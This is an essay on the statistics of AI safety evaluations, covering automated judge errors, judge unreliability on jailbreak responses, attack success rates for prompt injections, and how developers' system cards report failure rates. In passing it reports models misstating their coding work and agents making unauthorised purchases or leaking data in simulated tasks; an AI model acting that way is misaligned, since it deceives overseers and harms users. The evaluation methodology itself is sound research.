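Memory made the agents less safe, but the gap was 20 points according to the automated judge and 11 according to a human reviewer. In about half of their disagreements, the judge had flagged routine office work as a violation. In others, it cited private information that the response didn't contain, or treated a student's own records as a leak when the agent sent them to that student. Among responses written with memory, the judge raised 58 false alarms in 252 cases using invented university emails, but only two in 186 cases drawn from real Enron correspondence.

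Correcting both rates with the error rates measured on the memoryless agent would not have helped. The corrected gap would be 22 points, further from the truth than the raw one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why. When two models share a validation set, the specificity cancels out of the difference between their corrected rates:

corrected gap = (*r*(B) − *r*(A)) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

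The denominator is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so a shared correction always enlarges the observed gap and never removes a false one. If we corrected model A with the specificity of 0.96 measured on B, A's failure rate would come out at zero instead of 3.4%. In general, using B's error rates for A creates an error of

[ *p*(A) × (*s*(A) − *s*(B)) − (1 − *p*(A)) × (*c*(A) − *c*(B)) ] / (*s*(B) + *c*(B) − 1).

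At low failure rates, the specificity term is the largest. Dividing by *s* + *c* − 1 increases the error only slightly for a good judge, whose divisor is 0.87, but multiplies it by ten for a judge whose divisor is 0.1.

Fiedler found judges that bad on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The judge saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but labels from the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points, which wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma. Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen correction produced an interval more than 110 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

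Fiedler proposes comparing *s* + *c* − 1 between the two models before sharing a validation set. The check is worth making, but it can miss a difference in specificity, which is the problem that matters most for safety. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were 0.87 and 0.99 on A and 0.90 and 0.96 on B, *s* + *c* − 1 would be 0.86 for both, yet using B's error rates for A would lower A's estimate by 3.5 points. Evaluators of rare failures should compare the specificities directly.

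Distinguishing a specificity of 0.99 from one of 0.96 with 80% power requires labelling about 420 truly safe responses from each model, more than the 300 that each gave on the benchmark. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, which compared different wordings of the same requests, a person labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person and the judge agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86), and agreement was similar across the language groups. This makes a large difference in error rates between the groups unlikely, but 55 to 75 responses per group are too few to rule out a difference of a few percentage points.

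For a benchmark of 300 items, it is simpler to have people read the 33 responses the judge flagged, which removes every false alarm from both models' counts. People can then label a random sample of the other 567 to look for failures the judge missed. Having people label all 600 responses would cost about $1,100 at the price paid for StrongREJECT's ratings. Automated judges save much more money when each model gives tens of thousands of responses.

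### Judges on responses to attacks

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless responses, then use it on responses that a model gave under attack, which can look quite different. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges cope with this change. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and ran them against four open models, using five methods that ranged from plain requests to automated attacks. A judge built for StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. (One passage of the paper says 6,442, but the two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to the larger figure.)

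The labels ran from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. People rated 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five of the screening judge's flags in this collection were false alarms. The paper swaps the two percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless.

The researchers then tried four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper's text gives the judges' average accuracy as 57%, but one of its captions gives 53%. Accuracy varied with both the model and the attack. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge overall, which could distort comparisons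 between small and large models.

These near-chance results don't carry over to ordinary use, because one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the collection. The test therefore left out the plain refusals that make up most of a normal run. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 9,900 are safe, and the screening judge wrongly flags 198 of the safe ones. A second judge might pass only 20% of those 198 and catch 90% of the unsafe responses, for an accuracy of 55% on a balanced test. If it also passed 99.5% of the other safe responses, it would pass 98% of all the safe responses in the run.

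The study also can't measure sensitivity in the usual sense. People never saw the unsafe responses that the screening judge passed as safe, so nobody knows how many there were or whether the other judges would have caught them.

False alarms matter most where researchers count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many attempts. To correct for them, the paper multiplies each attack success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack that had looked most effective came last after this correction. The correction is probably too severe for prompts with several flagged responses. If 22% of flags are genuine, five independent flags on one prompt include at least one genuine failure 71% of the time. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

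Using more judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests the four judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. Three of them were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges had mislabelled. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this overlap on a different task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for effective sample size, nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would have happened on almost none if their errors had been independent.

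*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a partial remedy called ReliableBench, made up of the 41 requests from its difficult collection on which the judges were most accurate. Even on these, average accuracy was only 70%, and that figure is probably slightly too high because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy.

Keeping only the items that are easy to judge makes the labels more reliable but narrows coverage. The paper suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence, so this selection could leave out whole kinds of harm. If model A's failures were mostly propaganda and model B's mostly violence, A would look safer on ReliableBench even if it failed more often overall. A model that failed on none of the 41 items could still have a true failure rate of up to 7% on requests of this kind. The subset is better suited to comparing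 attacks, where success rates are high and judge errors are the main worry, than to showing that one model rarely fails.

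## What published failure rates report and what they should

Developers usually publish their safety test results in the system cards they release with their models. An outsider who wants to know whether one model is safer than another has to work from the percentages in these cards. How much the percentages can show depends on the details reported with them, such as how many test items the developer used and how it chose them.

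### What developers print beside a rate

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives a headline rate for harmful requests, which is the share of responses that didn't help with the harm. The prompts covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%), compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. The table doesn't give the number of prompts or explain the "±", and Anthropic refers readers to the Opus 5 card for most of its method.

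If "±" is a textbook 95% margin, Fable 5.1's figure corresponds to about 3,600 independent responses and Opus 5's to about 53,000. Anthropic pools results with and without extended reasoning for models that offer both, which might double the count for Opus 5 but wouldn't multiply it by nearly 15. Fable 5.1's margin on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, corresponds to about 28,000 responses. Something else must differ between these runs, but we can't tell what from the table.

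Other figures suggest that Anthropic used the textbook interval or something close to it. On child safety, Fable 5.1's rate on claude.ai is 99.98% (± 0.05%), a range that extends above 100%. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have no margin. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the lowest rate among recent models, compared with 0.01% for Fable 5 and 0.03% for Mythos 5. If that test also had about 3,600 responses, the upper bound for Fable 5.1 would be 0.08% by the rule of three, so the test couldn't distinguish the three models.

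The same card also reports exact counts from an outside test. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, had an automated attacker seek information on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, where the information has both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. From these counts, readers can calculate a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 7.0% for the dual-use queries and an upper bound of 3.0% for the harmful ones.

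The GPT-6 Astra card is just as uneven. OpenAI prints 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak results and explains where the prompts came from. But it gives only percentages in a table on how often models caused harm, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, during simulated office work. Astra caused harm in 3.4% of cases, and in 3.0% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for permission. OpenAI writes that the policy "reduced this rate further". An unpaired test would need about 30,000 tasks per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a drop this small, though a paired test might need far fewer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, and about 150 tasks per condition would probably be enough to detect that drop. Because the table omits the number of tasks, a reader can be fairly confident about Sol's improvement but not about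 Astra's.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* presents automated safety results as absolute percentage changes in performance. A one-point change could mean that the failure rate halved, from 2% to 1%, or fell only slightly, from 20% to 19%. Google now also publishes much longer documents. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, October 2026) has separate sections on jailbreak robustness, outside testing and whether the model recognises evaluations.

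Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials, presumably Claude 2's four flagged prompts out of 328. None of the nine reported how strongly results on related items were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately. Gray Swan's counts appeared after the review, so practice may be improving slightly.

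Even a precise rate is of little use if the reader can't tell what it measures. In a November forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticised a figure from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge scored evaluation awareness at least 6 out of 10, the level at which awareness appears to shape something the model does. cheema finds the wording confusing and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

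### Attack success rates from different documents

According to Kaur's summary, Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that attack success rates rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems, partly because of the number of attempts. Gray Swan also tested Astra with 1,810 *prompt injections*, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as web pages. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra across 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

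Suppose another developer reports that attacks on its model succeed 2% of the time, counting one attempt per scenario. This isn't directly comparable to Astra's 8.5%, which is the share of scenarios where at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. If every attempt on the other model had an independent 2% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 26% of the time, about the same as for Sol, even though the reported figures make the model look four times as robust as Astra. Astra's rate for single attempts can't be calculated without more data. It would be about 0.6% if all scenarios were equally vulnerable, but 8.5% if attacks always worked on 8.5% of scenarios and never on the rest.

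This problem arises when a journalist or a buyer compares numbers from two companies' documents, but not in OpenAI's comparison, which tested both models on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. OpenAI cautions against comparing new results even with those in its own older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

Benchmarks also differ in quality. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* rates their reliability using 57 ways a benchmark can go wrong and 196 ways to reduce those risks. Its 26 overall scores range from 0.115 to 0.706 on a 0-to-1 scale, and only two are above 0.5. The public page identifies each benchmark only by a code, so readers can't look up the score of the benchmark behind a particular failure rate.

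### What official guidance covers

Official standards are still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

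In a companion report, AI 800-3, NIST asks evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. In one of the report's examples, a group of language models scored roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables of data and the other of questions about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models tended to give consistent results each time they saw the same question, but their performance varied more from one question to another. They were less consistent on repeated logic problems, so running both tasks again would improve precision more on the logic problems, which the two averages don't show.

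The most detailed international advice is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, to use a power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough items, and to score every model's outputs by the same criteria. It also advises them to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and to record every change to the procedure and how it affected the results.

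This advice is mainly for tests of what models can do, though it would suit a safety benchmark well. The Network explicitly leaves out red-team testing (including automated tests of refusal), tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Someone reporting a failure rate therefore has to adapt the advice.

The Network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (meaning that results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. An outsider would struggle to check any of these from a percentage alone.

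### A minimum report

Kaur proposes a 22-field template that a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm before using a clean result as evidence of safety. Kaur says laboratories already have all the data the template needs. They do have the counts, but one field requires the rate at which the testing procedure wrongly implicates an acceptable model, which Kaur admits elsewhere is hard to estimate.

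Teams are more likely to use a shorter list. The nine entries below are ordered roughly from most to least value for the effort, so a team that stops partway will still have used its time well.

1. The claim, including the kind of request and the product it covers. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.3% of Anthropic's harmful requests and Opus 5 on 3.7%. On claude.ai, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.5% and Opus 5 on 1.5%. Both gaps are much larger than the margins of error, so the safer model on this test depends on the product. A reader who sees only one pair of numbers could easily choose the wrong model.

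2. The number of failures, the number of items and the number of responses per item. Without them, nobody outside the company can calculate an interval or tell whether the rate counts prompts or responses. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the flags were independent and the models equally prone to them, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The percentage reduction alone, 53%, would not have been enough for this calculation.

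3. The label that each model received on each item. With only the totals for models A and B, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.16. A developer who won't release the labels can still publish four numbers: the items that both models failed, that only A failed, that only B failed and that neither failed. These are all that a McNemar test needs.

4. Which items belong together. Anthropic explains that its new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. A reader who knew only the total might count 160 independent conversations, but with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2 they would be worth about 57. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (± 14%), which is the textbook margin for about 47 independent conversations. If these also came ten to a scenario, with the same correlation,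 the margin should be about 23 points.

5. The interval, the method behind it and the population it describes. A reader who doesn't know whether "±" means one standard error or a 95% margin could be wrong about the uncertainty by a factor of two. The population matters too. NIST found that the usual formula gives valid intervals for claims about similar questions but needlessly wide ones for claims about the exact questions in the benchmark.

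6. The rule for selecting items, including which models' failures influenced it. In a description of its safety work on Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The gap is so large that about 25 prompts per model would probably have been enough to detect it, so the number of prompts hardly matters here. Their origin matters a great deal. If attackers wrote them to defeat earlier models, as they did for the fixed jailbreak tests in the system card, the gap exaggerates Astra's advantage.

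7. The judge's errors, measured separately for each model. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the request and then add practical details meant to reduce harm, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. Without a human check of both models' responses, a reader can't tell how much of the gap is more dangerous advice and how much is a style that the grader happens to penalise.

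8. The smallest difference that the test had a good chance of detecting. OpenAI notes that Astra did worse than Sol on hateful content in a test with images, but that the difference "is not statistically significant". That could mean that the difference is negligible or that the test was too small to detect an important one. Kaur wants developers to choose this threshold before the test, since otherwise they could pick one that suits the result.

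9. The analysis plan, dated before the results came in. It should name the main comparison and list the others. Without a plan, a reader can't tell whether the headline was the only comparison the developer made or the best of fifty. The change log in OpenAI's card is useful but serves another purpose. It records revisions made after publication, such as corrected scores for a health test that OpenAI had misconfigured.

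The judge's errors are seventh because measuring them takes human labour. When failures are rare, these errors can easily matter more than anything ranked above them: false alarms from a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate could account for most of A's 12 failures. The plan is last because it adds little without the rest. It costs little, but the developer gives up the freedom to choose a flattering comparison later.

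### Rewriting "A is nearly twice as safe as B"

Model A failed on 4% of 300 items and model B on 7%. B's failure rate is 1.75 times A's, so a company might announce that A is nearly twice as safe. But A responded safely 96% of the time and B 93%, so the company could equally say that A is safe 3% more often. Both descriptions are arithmetically correct, but the difference sounds huge in the first and trivial in the second.

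A ratio also doesn't show how common failures are. OpenAI writes that Sol's rate of misleading claims about its coding work exceeded Astra's "by 4x", but gives the rates themselves only in a chart. That description would fit rates of 40% for Sol and 10% for Astra, or 0.4% and 0.1%.

Nor do the totals for A and B establish that the true ratio is above 1. Its 95% interval, calculated on a logarithmic scale, runs from about 0.9 to 3.5. The data would support a paragraph like this:

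> We gave models A and B the same 300 hand-written harmful requests, once each, under the same settings. A gave unsafe responses to 12 (4.0%, 95% Wilson interval 2.3% to 6.9%) and B to 21 (7.0%, 4.6% to 10.5%). B's rate was 3 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points, so we can't say with confidence which model fails less often on requests of this kind. A test of this size would reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more. We treated the requests as independent and the labels as correct. We did not measure how often either model fails in ordinary use.

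The company could write a headline that is less exciting than the original but not much longer, such as "Model A failed fewer safety tests than model B, but the gap may be due to chance."

If the item-by-item labels showed that A and B had nine failures in common, the company could make the stronger claim that A failed significantly less often than B on requests of this kind (exact McNemar p = 0.035). The 95% interval for the ratio would narrow to between about 1.1 and 2.8. "Nearly twice" would still be too precise, because the data would fit a small advantage almost as well as a large one.

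If the 300 requests came from 30 templates, the company would have to widen all these intervals. If it had chosen the requests because an earlier version of B failed on them, no wording would make the comparison valid, and the paragraph should just report the counts and explain how the company selected the requests.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Publishing test items carries two risks, and some developers will object to it for these reasons. The items can end up in training data, which spoils them as tests, and a public collection of effective jailbreaks could help criminals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination.

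Readers can check most of the statistics without seeing the prompts. A developer could release a file of 300 rows, one per item, each with a code for the item, a code for its template, a broad category of harm and the label given to each model's response. Anyone could use it to run a paired test, allow for clustering or reweight the categories. A model trained on the file would learn nothing about how to answer the items. Very fine categories might show attackers where a model is weak, so the developer may have to keep them broad, which makes reweighting less accurate.

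Outsiders can't tell from a file without text whether the labels are right or the items are good, so someone independent has to read the items. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST, the US agency, announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see. Researchers and other experts can contribute datasets, and NIST reports how leading models compare on them. Kaur also recommends independent evaluators because a company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, which better statistics can't remove.

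Cost is a more serious obstacle for small teams. The Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. A team with 300 items usually can't afford the 900 it would need to compare models as close as A and B.

A small team can still describe what it did, because the first six entries on the list mostly use information it already has. Checking the judge costs more, but having people read the 33 responses it flagged for A and B would cost only about $60 at the price paid for StrongREJECT's human ratings. Requiring every report to include its counts would not shut small teams out, as requiring every benchmark to have 1,000 items would. Large laboratories can't use lack of money as an excuse, and the documents in Kaur's review were about leading models.

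The third objection is that error bars can make a bad test look scientific. For example, OpenAI's confidence intervals for the fixed jailbreak test in the Astra card don't account for bias in the choice of prompts. OpenAI explains beside the table where the prompts came from, but anyone who copies the numbers into a news story may leave that out.

This is a good argument against publishing an interval on its own, which is why the list puts the claim first and the interval fifth. It is a weaker argument for leaving the interval out, because a bare "94.67%" already looks precise and gives readers no reason to distrust the decimals. A developer can reduce the risk by stating in the same sentence which errors the interval covers, for example "allowing for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for grading errors". If the test is unfair to one of the models, the developer should drop the comparison.
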